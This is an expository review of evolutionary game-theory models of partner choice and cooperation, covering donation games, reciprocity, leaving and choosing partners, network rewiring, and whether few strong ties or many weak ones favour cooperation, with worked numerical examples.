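# Strong Ties or Many Ties: How Partner-Choice Strategies Evolve in Repeated Cooperation Games

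## Cooperation games, repeated meetings and limited time for relationships

In evolutionary biology, partner choice is any rule by which an individual decides whom to approach, help, stay with or leave. The decision matters because time for socialising is limited. A monkey that spends its midday rest grooming one companion cannot groom another in that time, and a person who gives every free evening to two friends has none left for others. Any of these companions might later share food or take the individual's side in a fight, so how an individual divides its time affects how much help it can expect, and from whom. Biologists study this problem with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how inherited behaviours spread when the payoff from each depends on what others do.

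Most people report dividing their social energy unevenly. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, asked 906 people to split 100 per cent of their social energy among their five closest relationships, the next ten, and the 135 or so beyond those. On average, participants gave 58 per cent to the closest five, 25 per cent to the next ten and 17 per cent to everyone else. That is nearly 12 per cent for each close friend and about an eighth of one per cent for each acquaintance. Individual answers varied a good deal, and the researchers had described the three circles beforehand, which may have influenced the answers. The survey also records only how people think they spend their effort. Whether spending it that way leaves more descendants depends on the burden and benefit of helping, which biologists study using a game.

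### The donation game

Two players meet, and each decides whether to help without knowing what the other will do. Helping costs the helper an amount c and brings the other player a benefit b, where b is greater than c. Game theorists call helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection". Hruschka and Henrich (2006), in *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation*, illustrate the problem with a benefit of 200 and a cost of 100, which gives these payoffs to the player named on the left:

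| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 100 | −100 |
| Player defects | 200 | 0 |

A player earns 100 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both defect, each earns nothing, 100 less than if both had cooperated. This conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, and the donation game is its simplest form.

Individuals in an evolutionary model don't have to reason this out. Each inherits a strategy from its parent, and the payoff stands for fitness, the expected number of descendants, so a strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the average payoffs in a population of N individuals, i of them cooperators, where any two are equally likely to meet. A cooperator earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). With 51 cooperators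 and 50 defectors, and the payoffs above, the cooperators average 0 and the defectors 102. This gap is the same however many cooperators there are, so the cooperators dwindle until none remain. As they do, average fitness falls from 100 in a population of cooperators to 0 in a population of defectors.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better. Alternatives arise by mutation, a random change in an inherited strategy. When each pair meets only once, defection is stable but cooperation is not, since one defector among a hundred cooperators earns 200 while each cooperator earns 98.

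### Why meeting again changes the result

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that cooperation could benefit two individuals who met repeatedly, because each could make its help depend on the other's past behaviour. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised.

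Suppose that after every round the same pair meets again with probability w. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat players help each other throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A player who always defects takes b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat can therefore hold its ground against defectors when (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which rearranges to

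w > c/b.

With a benefit of 200 and a cost of 100, reciprocating with a reciprocator earns more than defecting only if the chance of another meeting, w, exceeds one half. If w is 0.8, a pair plays five rounds on average, and a reciprocator earns 500 from another reciprocator, while a defector would earn 200. If w is 0.3, the reciprocator earns only about 143, so defecting earns more.

Repetition supports cooperation only if players respond to what their partners do. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied players who learn only a single probability of cooperating, which doesn't depend on the partner's last move. They proved that such a population ends up defecting even when pairs always stay together, because players have no reason to give up payoff today to help a partner who will behave the same way tomorrow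 regardless.

Reciprocity is also hard to establish. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 100 in the first round of each partnership and never earns it back. When w is 0.8 and players are paired at random in a large population, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection only if more than a quarter of the population already plays it. Mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat, because one accidental defection between two players using it sets off a long run of retaliation. Nowak explains that a more generous version copes better because it forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is half the time for the payoffs used here.

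Cooperation can also break down more slowly. Where everyone reciprocates and mistakes are rare, individuals who help unconditionally earn as much as reciprocators, so their numbers can grow by chance, and defectors can easily exploit a population full of them. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, describes cooperation as "never fully stable" and subject to cycles of collapse and rebuilding. The inequality above shows when reciprocity can be beneficial, but meeting it does not guarantee that a population will start or keep reciprocating.

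### Following a simulated population

Nowak's 2026 study uses an agent-based model, a simulation that follows individuals with inherited strategies and records which strategies spread. Each individual's strategy is a list of probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round or two. The simulation repeats two steps. In the first, everyone picks a co-player and collects a payoff from a long repeated game. In the second, everyone may change strategy, either by adopting a random new one, which represents mutation, or by copying someone else, which represents reproduction. Mutation happens with a small probability. Otherwise, the individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population, and the better the other has done, the more likely the individual is to copy it.

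Nowak ran this process on donation games in which the helper gives up 95 per cent of what the recipient gains, conditions very unfavourable to cooperation. The populations swung between cooperation and defection, but with 1,000 individuals, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5 and 5 per cent, they spent nearly all their time cooperating. In large populations, a steady supply of mutants maintained a mixture of strategies, which slowed the drift towards unconditional helping. In populations of 100, more mutation shortened the periods of cooperation. Earlier work had mostly used small populations and rare mutation, and had concluded that helping can evolve only when helpers give up little relative to what recipients gain. That conclusion was due at least partly to the simulation settings.

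Most of what follows about partner choice rests on simulations, because the equations soon become unmanageable once individuals have many partners and a history with each. But a simulation gives results only for the settings somebody has tried, and it can be hard to tell which assumption produced them.

### Tie strength and the fixed budget

The standard repeated game pairs individuals at random and keeps them together. Hruschka and Henrich point out that people and other animals often leave a partner to look for a better one. Models of partner choice allow this, though their rules for leaving vary. They also need a way to represent how close a relationship is.

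Tie strength is a number recording how much two individuals have invested in each other, which affects how likely they are to help. Takano and Ichinose (2017), in *Evolution of Human-like Social Grooming Strategies regarding Richness and Group Size*, count the acts of grooming that one individual has directed at another. By grooming they mean any behaviour that builds a social relationship, including the ways people bond as well as monkeys picking through fur. Aubier and Kokko (2022), in *Volatile social environments can favour investments in quality over quantity*, use a value between 0 and 1 that grows when two individuals help each other and shrinks when one refuses. Each individual keeps its own estimate, so the two can disagree about how close they are.

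*Absence makes the heart grow fonder*, a study of phone calls, reports that friendships weaken quickly without a constant investment of time. An individual has to divide its limited time between old relationships and new ones. More ties therefore mean less time for each, which biologists call the quality–quantity trade-off. An individual can focus, putting most of its time into a few strong ties, or diversify, spreading it over many weaker ones.

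An individual with ten units of time might focus, giving five units to each of two partners, or diversify, giving one unit to each of ten. Which does better depends on how help responds to investment. If every unit adds ten percentage points to the chance that a partner will help when needed, both strategies yield one helper on average. If partners help anyone who has given them at least three units and ignore everyone else, the focuser has two helpers and the diversifier has none. If the first unit gives a 20 per cent chance of help and each further unit adds only five points, the focuser can expect 0.8 helpers and the diversifier two. The focuser also loses more when a partner dies, five units of investment rather than one. This difference is the starting point for social bet-hedging, the hypothesis that extra, weaker ties are worth having as insurance. Any model of the trade-off has to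 assume some relationship between investment and help, and its results can depend on which one it uses.

Modellers impose the budget in several ways. Takano and Ichinose allow each individual 300 acts of grooming in most of their simulations. In Aubier and Kokko's model, an individual that has found food can set aside 100 small packages for others, and one that hasn't can make 100 requests, so whatever goes to one partner is unavailable to the rest. In the simulation in *Modelling the Evolution of Social Structure*, agents determine the size of their own budget by choosing each round whether to socialise or look for food.

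Real budgets seem looser than this, at least for people with few contacts. In *Time as a limited resource*, Miritello, Moro and colleagues (2013) analysed 9 billion calls among 20 million mobile phone users and measured tie strength by talking time. Up to a point somewhere between 10 and 40 contacts, users with more contacts spent more time on each. Beyond that point, time per contact fell, and among users with very large networks total talking time levelled off. The records compare different people, so they don't show what happens when one person makes a new friend, and they leave out calls to other operators and face-to-face conversations. Still, they suggest that a strictly fixed budget describes large networks better than small ones.

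### Whether to help, and how to divide the help

Theorists adopted the donation game to find out whether helping can survive among individuals who would gain by refusing. The literature often confuses this question with that of how an individual already willing to help should divide its effort. Answering one does not necessarily answer the other. For instance, the condition w > c/b applies to a single pair and does not determine how many partners an individual should have.

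Several of the main models deal only with how individuals divide their effort. Aubier and Kokko explicitly assume that individuals are willing to help, and give them no option to cheat. Their simulated animals inherit a readiness to ask strangers for food and a readiness to give it to them, and selection acts on these two traits because well-fed individuals live longer. Takano and Ichinose go further and split the population into two groups. One group helps according to a fixed rule and never evolves, while the other evolves ways of distributing its grooming to win that help. Takano and Ichinose leave the joint evolution of grooming and helping to future work.

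Hruschka and Henrich address both problems. Their players can inherit a tendency to always defect, and players without it can evolve in how they treat strangers and how much disappointment they tolerate before dropping a partner. However, Hruschka and Henrich fix the number of partners a player can remember, at three in most runs and between one and eight in the others, so this number cannot evolve.

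Treating the problems separately keeps the models manageable, though in nature they are probably connected. Suppose an individual meets one partner a day, and each partner has a 10 per cent chance each day of dying or moving away. With two partners, it meets each one every other day, and the chance that a given partner will still be there next time is 0.81. With ten partners, it meets each one every tenth day, and the chance falls to 0.35. At a benefit of 200 and a cost of 100, reciprocity requires a chance above 0.5, so it can persist in the two strong ties but not in the ten weak ones. A model that assumes individuals are willing to help omits this effect and may therefore overestimate the value of weak ties.

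## How the models let players choose and leave partners

A player who can leave a partner can respond to defection without defecting in return. Models of partner choice differ in what players know about one another, what they can decide, and what happens to a player whose partner leaves, and whether cooperation spreads depends heavily on these details.

### Leaving after a defection

The simplest rule is out-for-tat, under which a player cooperates, stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, in *Leave and let leave*, studied its effect in isolation by letting players respond to a partner only by staying or leaving. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and knows only what its current partner has just done. A strategy specifies whether to cooperate, whether to stay with a partner who cooperates and whether to stay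 with one who defects, so there are eight possible strategies, including out-for-tat.

At the start of each round, single players pair up at random. Everyone plays, and then each player stays or leaves. If either partner leaves, both enter the pool of singles. Some players die, and their surviving partners also enter the pool. Newcomers replace the dead, usually copying the strategies that earned most. A player whose partner leaves therefore loses only that relationship, and in the next round it meets someone new who knows nothing about its past.

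In populations of 400, cooperation almost disappeared when players lived for an average of five rounds. At 20 rounds, populations could move back and forth between low and high cooperation, and at 50, substantial cooperation developed whichever strategy the population started with. For example, one population with the 50-round lifespan began with cooperators who never left a partner. Defectors who stayed with cooperators and left other defectors multiplied at first, but after those cooperators died out, the defectors had nobody left to exploit for long. Out-for-tat players took over because they left a defector after one round and stayed with a cooperator until one of them died. Some defectors survived alongside them. Izquierdo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a version in which finding a new partner takes time.

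### Who is in the pool

Out-for-tat works by changing the mix of players who are looking for a partner. Suppose half of a large population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and everyone leaves a defector. Two cooperators may still be separated by chance, as in the model in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*. In this example, they stay together with probability 0.9 after each round. All other pairs split, and the single players then pair up at random.

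Let m be the fraction of the population that consists of cooperators with a cooperative partner. After a round, 0.9m of the population stays in its pairs. The pool receives the remaining cooperators, 0.5 − 0.9m, and all the defectors, 0.5, so its total size is 1 − 0.9m. A cooperator in the pool meets another cooperator with probability (0.5 − 0.9m)/(1 − 0.9m). The population is in a steady state when new cooperative pairs form as fast as chance breaks up old ones:

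0.1m = (0.5 − 0.9m)²/(1 − 0.9m).

Multiplying out gives 0.9m² − m + 0.25 = 0, which has the solutions 0.38 and 0.73. Cooperators make up only half the population, so m must be 0.38.

In a population of 1,000, 380 cooperators play with one another in each round and 120 play with defectors. Chance separates 38 of the 380, who join the 120 in the pool. The pool now holds 158 cooperators and 500 defectors, so cooperators make up half the population but only 24 per cent of the pool. When the pool pairs up again, 24 per cent of its 158 cooperators find another cooperator, which is 38 players, the same number that chance separated.

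A cooperator thus has a cooperative partner 76 per cent of the time and averages about 0.76b − c per round. A defector returns to the pool after every round, so it averages 0.24b. Cooperators earn more than defectors if 0.52b exceeds c, which requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above about 1.9. With random pairing, they would earn c less than defectors, however large the benefit. At a benefit of 200 and a cost of 100, cooperators average 52 and defectors 48.

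The lead depends on how common cooperators are. With the same equations and payoffs, the two types earn equal amounts when cooperators make up one third of the population and again when they make up two thirds. Below one third, cooperators find each other too rarely and die out. Above two thirds, a defector soon finds another cooperator to exploit, so defectors increase. Any population that starts with more than a third of its members cooperating should settle at two thirds. In general, such a mixture is possible when cooperative pairs last more than ((b + c)/(b − c))² rounds on average. Křivan and Cressman derived this condition, which appears in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*. With these payoffs the threshold is nine rounds, and the pairs in the example last ten.

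Leaving is a weaker defence than retaliation in this comparison. If pairs could not separate and had the same 0.9 chance of another round, tit-for-tat could resist defectors at any benefit-to-cost ratio above about 1.1. Tit-for-tat keeps a defector in a pair where it gains nothing more, while out-for-tat leaves the defector free to exploit someone else. Russell and colleagues also proved that leaving can raise cooperation among the learning players described earlier only if those players differ enough in how often they cooperate.

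### Why cooperation has to start slowly

Real players can retaliate against some partners and leave others. Economists study this in voluntarily separable repeated games, in which either player can end the partnership after any round and look for someone else. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara analysed a prisoner's dilemma of this kind in 2009. Players can base their strategy on anything that has happened in the current partnership, but they learn nothing about a new partner's history.

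In such a game, a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round cannot be stable, even if everyone plays tit-for-tat. A mutant can defect, leave before its partner retaliates, and do the same to the next partner. With the payoffs used here, the mutant earns 200 in every round, while the others earn 100 when they play one another.

One solution is to begin every partnership with a few rounds of mutual defection and cooperate only with partners who stay. Theorists call this opening the trust-building phase. It makes each new partnership expensive, so that running from one to the next stops being worthwhile. Suppose that partners who want to stay together manage it with probability 0.8 after each round. The average payoffs per round are then:

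| Opening rounds of defection | Player who then cooperates | Mutant who defects when cooperation begins, then leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 80 | 89 |
| 2 | 64 | 52 |

One opening round is not quite enough to deter the mutant, but two are. Cooperators who take this precaution earn 64 rather than 100.

By this reasoning, the option to leave might harm cooperation. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Repeated games with partner choice* by simulating populations of 100 players with and without the option. They represented each strategy as a small machine with internal states. The current state determines whether the player cooperates, defects or leaves, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Successive mutations can produce almost any strategy, so the result does not depend on which few strategies the researchers chose to include.

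Graser and colleagues found that cooperation was at least as common with the option to leave as without it, at every combination of benefit and expected duration they tried. On average it was 42 per cent higher, though they caution that the exact figure depends on the range of benefits, which they varied from one to six times the cost.

Sorting in the pool is part of the explanation. Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that defect in the first round and then cooperate. If the partner keeps defecting, one strategy defects permanently and the other leaves. While defectors are rare, permanent defection hurts them more because it ties them to a partner who gives them nothing. As they become common, leaving hurts them more because they meet one another more often in the pool. When the two strategies compete directly, the one that leaves does better on every path where cooperation eventually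 prevails.

Populations also escape universal defection sooner when players can leave. Among players who only defect, a mutant who defects and then leaves earns the same as everyone else, so this strategy can spread by chance. Once it has spread, another mutant can invade by defecting once and then cooperating with anyone who stays, since only others like itself stay. This can happen however short partnerships are, whereas reciprocity without the option to leave can invade a population of defectors only if partnerships last long enough.

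None of these cooperative populations is permanently secure. Mutants who have lost the ability to leave can accumulate by chance, as unconditional helpers do among reciprocators, and defectors then invade. Being able to leave raises average cooperation, but the cycles of collapse and recovery continue.

### Restarting and exit as limits on control

A pair can also start again without separating. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) gave each player a fixed sequence of moves, such as two defections followed by cooperation forever. Two partners work through their sequences as long as their moves match. If one cooperates and the other defects, both go back to the beginning, so a player who cheats must repeat the opening defections.

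Russell and colleagues proved that, when players are very patient, a cooperative sequence is stable only if its number of opening defections exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the donation game this ratio is c/(b − c). When the benefit b is 200 and the cost c is 100, the ratio is 1, so players need two opening defections, as in the table above.

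However, evolution may not produce the shortest safe opening. Russell and colleagues simulated sequences of seven moves from 100,000 starting populations, and the sequences that the most populations evolved towards had longer openings than stability required. A player who cooperates as early as possible does badly while many others are still defecting. Longer sequences and greater patience reduced the share of starting populations that end in pure defection towards zero, but only if pairs never restart by accident. Accidental restarts make honest partners repeat the low-payoff opening too, and a sizeable share of starting populations can then still end in pure defection.

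The option to leave also limits how much one player can control both players' payoffs. When the chance of another round is fixed, a player can sometimes enforce a set relation between the two players' total payoffs, whatever the partner does, by adjusting its later moves to correct for earlier rounds. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proved that if the partner can leave, a player can enforce only relations that hold on average within every single round, because the partner may leave before a later correction. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the controlling player must therefore cooperate with the same probability in every round, regardless of what the partner has done. If it always cooperates, it guarantees only that twice its own total plus three times its partner's equals 15 for each round they spend together. Kangas does not model what happens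 to players after they part, so the theorem covers control only within a relationship and does not show which strategies would evolve.

### Choosing and refusing by expected payoff

In the models described so far, players can reject a partner but cannot choose the next one. In 1994, Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion introduced a model in which players remember one another and seek out the partners they prefer. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues examined it in detail, with populations of 30, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*.

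Each player keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can expect from every other player. At first all the estimates are the same. In each round, a player makes an offer to the individual with the highest estimate, accepts every offer from anyone whose estimate reaches a minimum tolerance level, and refuses the others. It may therefore play several games in one round. After an interaction that paid U, it updates its estimate for that partner:

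new estimate = ω × old estimate + (1 − ω) × U,

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the past. Suppose that ω is 0.7, the initial estimate is 3 and the tolerance level is 1.6. A cooperator who meets a defector receives 0 in this game, so its estimate drops to 2.1 and it will still play. If the partner defects again, the estimate drops to 1.47 and the cooperator refuses any further offers. Had the partner cooperated in the second game, which pays 3, the estimate would have recovered to 2.37.

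A player whose offer is refused receives a small payoff instead of playing a game. It includes that payoff in its estimate of the player who refused, so it may eventually stop making offers to that player. A player who finds everyone intolerable neither makes nor accepts offers, and receives a separate payoff for sitting out. Because the population is small and closed, a player who defects too often runs out of partners, whereas in a large matching pool it could keep moving on to strangers.

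Most simulated populations evolved almost complete cooperation. Others settled into a pattern of a few early defections followed by lasting cooperation. When players were intolerant, or when refusal and isolation carried only small penalties, some populations ended with everyone alone. Ashlock and colleagues call these wallflower populations. In the earlier study, choice also helped some exploiters, who used it to find victims and kept them for a long time by defecting just rarely enough to remain tolerable.

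### Choosiness and the cost of finding someone new

How demanding a player should be depends on what it gives up by looking for a better partner. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008), the standard players set for partners evolves. Each individual inherits two traits that stay fixed for life. Its cooperativeness is the effort it makes for a partner, and its choosiness is the least cooperativeness it will accept. After each round, a player leaves if its partner's effort falls below this minimum. Both then receive new partners at random, and the search lowers their payoffs.

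McNamara explained in the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* that leaving is worthwhile only if better partners exist and enough time remains to benefit from one. Suppose searching lowers a player's payoff by 6 and has an even chance of finding a partner worth 3 more per round. A player with ten rounds to live gains 15 on average from the search, well above the 6 lost. A player with three rounds to live gains only 4.5 and should stay. If everyone were equally cooperative, searching would bring no gain at any age.

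Once some individuals are choosy, laziness becomes a disadvantage. Yam notes in *Choosiness for Cooperation* that individuals whose partners keep leaving lose more to searching than those who stay together. More cooperative individuals therefore do better, which improves the supply of good partners and makes it worthwhile to be choosier still. Choosiness and cooperation can rise together from an uncooperative start, provided that lives are long and mutation or a similar process keeps individuals different from one another. McNamara and colleagues found that the final level of cooperation depended critically on how much variation remained. Their players never retaliate or negotiate, so the mechanism could work in species with limited mental abilities.

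In some models, the penalty for searching is lost time. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, leaving is free, but an individual without a partner earns nothing until it meets one. It should be picky if meetings are frequent and partnerships last, and accept almost anyone if meetings are rare and partnerships short. Cooperation can survive quite severe penalties when players have information about potential partners. In one version of the model in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, each rejection halved a player's chance of taking part, yet about 80 per cent of behaviour remained cooperative and 43 per cent of individuals remained choosy. When each rejection cut the chance by nine tenths, the figures were still 72 and 37 per cent.

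Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, leave out the search for partners and assume that individuals have already sorted themselves until no two would both prefer to leave their present partners for each other. Individuals who care only about their own payoff can lose out because they get stuck in unproductive partnerships, as can those who care only about the pair's joint payoff, because they accept too small a share of it. One kind that prevails, even when individuals can't see each other's preferences, values the joint payoff only with partners of its own kind. Frictionless sorting is a useful limiting case, but it leaves out the waiting and the bad matches that make a reliable partner worth keeping.

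An individual who can replace its partner at once also has little reason to protect it, and may switch rather than rescue a partner in serious trouble. In the model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, partner choice usually made individuals more helpful when others could see them and less helpful when nobody could. Models that measure only cooperation in ordinary rounds can therefore overstate how much security partner choice provides.

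### Rewiring a network

Network models give a player many partners at once, while all the models above except the one with expected payoffs give it one at a time. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) places 1,000 players in a network where each starts with the same number of links, 30 in the main simulations. A player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects on all of them, and its fitness is the sum of its payoffs. It knows how its neighbours behave but nothing about the rest of the population.

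Everyone prefers a cooperator as a neighbour, including defectors. A player with a link to a defector tries to redirect it to one of the defector's other neighbours, chosen at random. The defector, if its neighbour is a cooperator, wants to keep the link. The outcome depends on their total payoffs Π, with the dissatisfied player A prevailing over B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(Π(A) − Π(B)))).

The constant β was 0.005 in most runs, which makes the contest close to a coin toss. For example, if the benefit is 2, the cost is 1, and a cooperator and a defector each have 30 neighbours, half of them cooperators, then the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 30. The cooperator wins this contest 46 per cent of the time. When it does, the defector loses a neighbour, though no player can lose its last link. The total number of links in the network stays constant.

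The result depended on how quickly players could rewire. Without rewiring, cooperators died out in these dense networks. Under an earlier rule for fixed networks and weak selection, cooperation requires a benefit-to-cost ratio higher than the average number of links, here 30. When players made about four link decisions for every change of strategy, cooperators took over at a ratio of only 2. Networks with more links per player required faster rewiring because there were more bad links to replace. Near the critical speed, the few surviving cooperators attracted so many links that they became hubs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, compared rewiring with moving to a new place and starting afresh, and found that rewiring generally favoured cooperation more. Experimenters have since given people similar control over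 their links in the laboratory.

### From choosing partners to dividing effort

The rewiring model builds in an advantage to having many partners, so its hubs don't show that many partners are beneficial in general. Santos and colleagues add up a player's payoffs over all its links, and a new link takes nothing away from the others. A cooperator with 60 neighbours gives up some payoff to help each of them, and each receives as much as it would from a cooperator with ten. Ashlock and colleagues measure fitness as the average payoff per interaction, so extra games of the same quality don't raise it. Neither model imposes a trade-off between the quality and quantity of partnerships, so neither can show whether an individual with limited time should focus on a few partners or spread its time over many.

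Most of these devices also treat a tie as either present or absent. Two cooperators who have been together for fifty rounds help each other no more than two who met a few rounds ago. In the choice-and-refusal model, players do keep graded running estimates of their partners, but these are based on what a partner has given, not on what the player has invested. Players use them only to decide whom to approach and whom to refuse.

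To study the division of effort, a model needs an allocation rule, which takes the current strength of each tie and returns the share of the budget that each partner will receive. A simple example raises every tie strength to a power a and divides the budget in proportion to the results. Suppose that an individual has ten units to give and three partners, with tie strengths of 6, 3 and 1:

| Power a | Strongest tie receives | Middle tie receives | Weakest tie receives |
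|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

If investment adds directly to tie strength, these choices compound. The strongest tie starts with 60 per cent of the total strength, and after one round it has 47 per cent when a is 0, 60 per cent when a is 1, and 69 per cent when a is 2. If offspring inherit a, selection can favour diversifying or focusing, so the modeller doesn't have to decide in advance how many partners each player should have. Takano and Ichinose let evolution shape a more flexible rule based on a curve called the beta function.

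A rule of this kind needs a separate provision for strangers. A stranger's tie strength is zero, so whenever a is above 0, a stranger receives nothing and no new relationship can begin. The modeller has to reserve part of the budget for newcomers or let that part evolve too, as Aubier and Kokko do with their animals' readiness to approach and feed strangers. If ties weaken without investment, leaving no longer has to be a separate decision, because an individual can end a relationship gradually by giving its time to someone else.

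## The case for a few strong ties

Reciprocity depends on partners meeting again, and an individual with few partners meets each of them more often. There are two other arguments for focusing on a few partners. Each member of a small circle has a reason to keep the others alive and well, because it could not easily replace them. Exploiters also find few victims when individuals deal mostly with partners they know.

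A short inequality expresses the claim about replacement. Suppose that a player's partner is in trouble and may not be there for the next round. In the model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, the player can pay a one-off cost a to raise the partner's chance of staying by Δw. If the partner disappears anyway, the player finds an equally good replacement with probability f. Helping when nobody is watching is worthwhile if

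(1 − f)Δw(b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

With a benefit of 200, a cost of 100 and a 0.8 chance of another round, the rest of a cooperative relationship is worth 500. Raising the partner's chance of staying by ten percentage points is worth up to 50 to a player with no alternative, but only 10 to one with an 80 per cent chance of finding a replacement. Someone with many friends has replacements, so they have less reason to carry out the rescue. As noted earlier, though, other potential partners usually make it more worthwhile to give help that others can see.

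### Friends, strangers and defectors

Hruschka and Henrich's simulation shows how a small circle of partners can shut out exploiters. Each player plays one donation game per round. It tries to pair with the partners it remembers, in order of preference, and a pair forms only if each player remembers the other. The remaining players pair at random. In most runs, a player can remember three partners.

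A cooperative player always helps its preferred partners, except when it makes a mistake. It also helps strangers while it has a free place in its memory, which is how it finds friends. Once its memory is full, it defects against strangers with a probability that evolves, which Hruschka and Henrich call cliquishness.

After each game, the player updates its preference for its partner with the same kind of weighted average that Ashlock and colleagues used, where d is the weight on the past and M is the latest payoff as a fraction of the highest possible payoff. The preference starts at zero, so it takes several good rounds to build up. If it falls below a threshold, the player forgets that partner. Both d and the threshold evolve.

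For example, Hruschka and Henrich gave a typical cliquish player a d of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15. They add 100 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, so at a benefit of 200 and a cost of 100, mutual cooperation gives an M of two thirds and helping a defector gives zero. After one cooperative round, the preference is 0.33. Two defections in a row reduce it to 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the friendship ends. After many cooperative rounds, the preference is close to 0.67, and two defections reduce it to 0.17, so the friendship survives. Cliquish players therefore drop new acquaintances more quickly than old friends, which protects good relationships from occasional mistakes.

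One player dies after each round, most likely one with low fitness, and another reproduces. Mutation turns defectors into cooperative players as often as the reverse, so without selection each type would make up half the population. In populations of 800, cooperative players made up 84 per cent at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, and 95 per cent at a ratio of 4. Where they did well, they usually evolved to defect on strangers 80 to 90 per cent of the time when their memories were full. They were most cliquish when the ratio was low.

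Starting with eight players in a population of 400, cliquish players consistently replaced unconditional defectors, even when 5 per cent of moves were mistakes. Out-for-tat players, who are always willing to help strangers, died out at the same error rate. When the only errors were failures to meet a preferred partner, out-for-tat players survived alongside defectors but couldn't replace them.

Like out-for-tat players, cliquish players spend most rounds with cooperative partners and leave defectors to meet one another in the pool. But when cliquish players enter the pool with a full memory, they rarely give anything to a defector, and they exploit anyone who helps strangers freely.

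This defence has limits. Cooperation declined steeply as the benefit-to-cost ratio fell from 4 towards 1. In populations of 100 with a ratio of 2, cooperative players lost their advantage when a fifth of all moves were mistakes. They also needed to find their friends reliably. If each attempt to meet a friend fails 70 per cent of the time, a player with one friend misses that friend in 70 per cent of rounds, while a player with three misses all of them in 34 per cent. At that failure rate, players who could remember fewer than three partners had no advantage over defectors. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, having a second friend added little benefit.

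A subtler exploiter might form friendships and defect only occasionally. Hruschka and Henrich tested one such strategy, letting its traits evolve while the cliquish players' traits stayed fixed. The cliquish players still made up 86 to 97 per cent of the population, except when the benefit of helping was no greater than the cost. Hruschka and Henrich acknowledge that another kind of occasional defector might do better.

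The friendships that formed lasted long enough for reciprocity to work. Of 49,038 relationships in one set that lasted more than one round, about 11 per cent ended after the second. Once a pair had played ten times, the chance that the relationship would continue settled at around 96 per cent, far above the 50 per cent needed for reciprocity to work at these payoffs.

All this supports refusing strangers once a player has enough friends. It doesn't show that three friends are better than eight, since the size of a player's memory can't evolve. A third friend also doesn't weaken the other two friendships, because friends always help each other by the same amount.

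### Giving more to stronger ties

Some network models do let the amount of interaction vary between ties. In Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, everyone has the same total time for interaction but may divide it differently. If pⱼ is the share of an individual's time that goes to partner j, its effective number of partners is

κ = 1/Σpⱼ².

Someone who divides time equally among ten partners has a κ of 10, but giving half to one partner and splitting the rest equally among the other nine lowers it to 3.6. Allen and colleagues proved that selection favours cooperation in a large network if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds an average of its members' κ values. If everyone devotes half their time to one partner, a ratio of 4 is enough, whereas ten equal ties each would require a ratio above 10. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016)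 similarly concludes that, for networks in general, cooperation does best in societies based on strong pairwise ties.

The theorem assumes that ties are permanent, that the game has only a small effect on reproduction, and that when someone dies, the neighbours compete to fill the vacancy. If individuals reproduce first and their offspring then displace a neighbour, cooperation never has an advantage on these networks, because helping a neighbour makes its offspring more likely to displace the helper. The theorem compares whole networks and doesn't show what would happen to one individual who began to focus while everyone else continued to diversify.

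Cooperation also depends on which individuals the strong ties connect. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, found that weakening ties between highly connected individuals and strengthening those between individuals with few neighbours reduced the benefit needed for cooperation. But Buesser and Tomassini (2012), in *Supercooperation in Evolutionary Games on Correlated Weighted Networks*, note that in earlier work, giving ties different strengths had little effect on the outcome.

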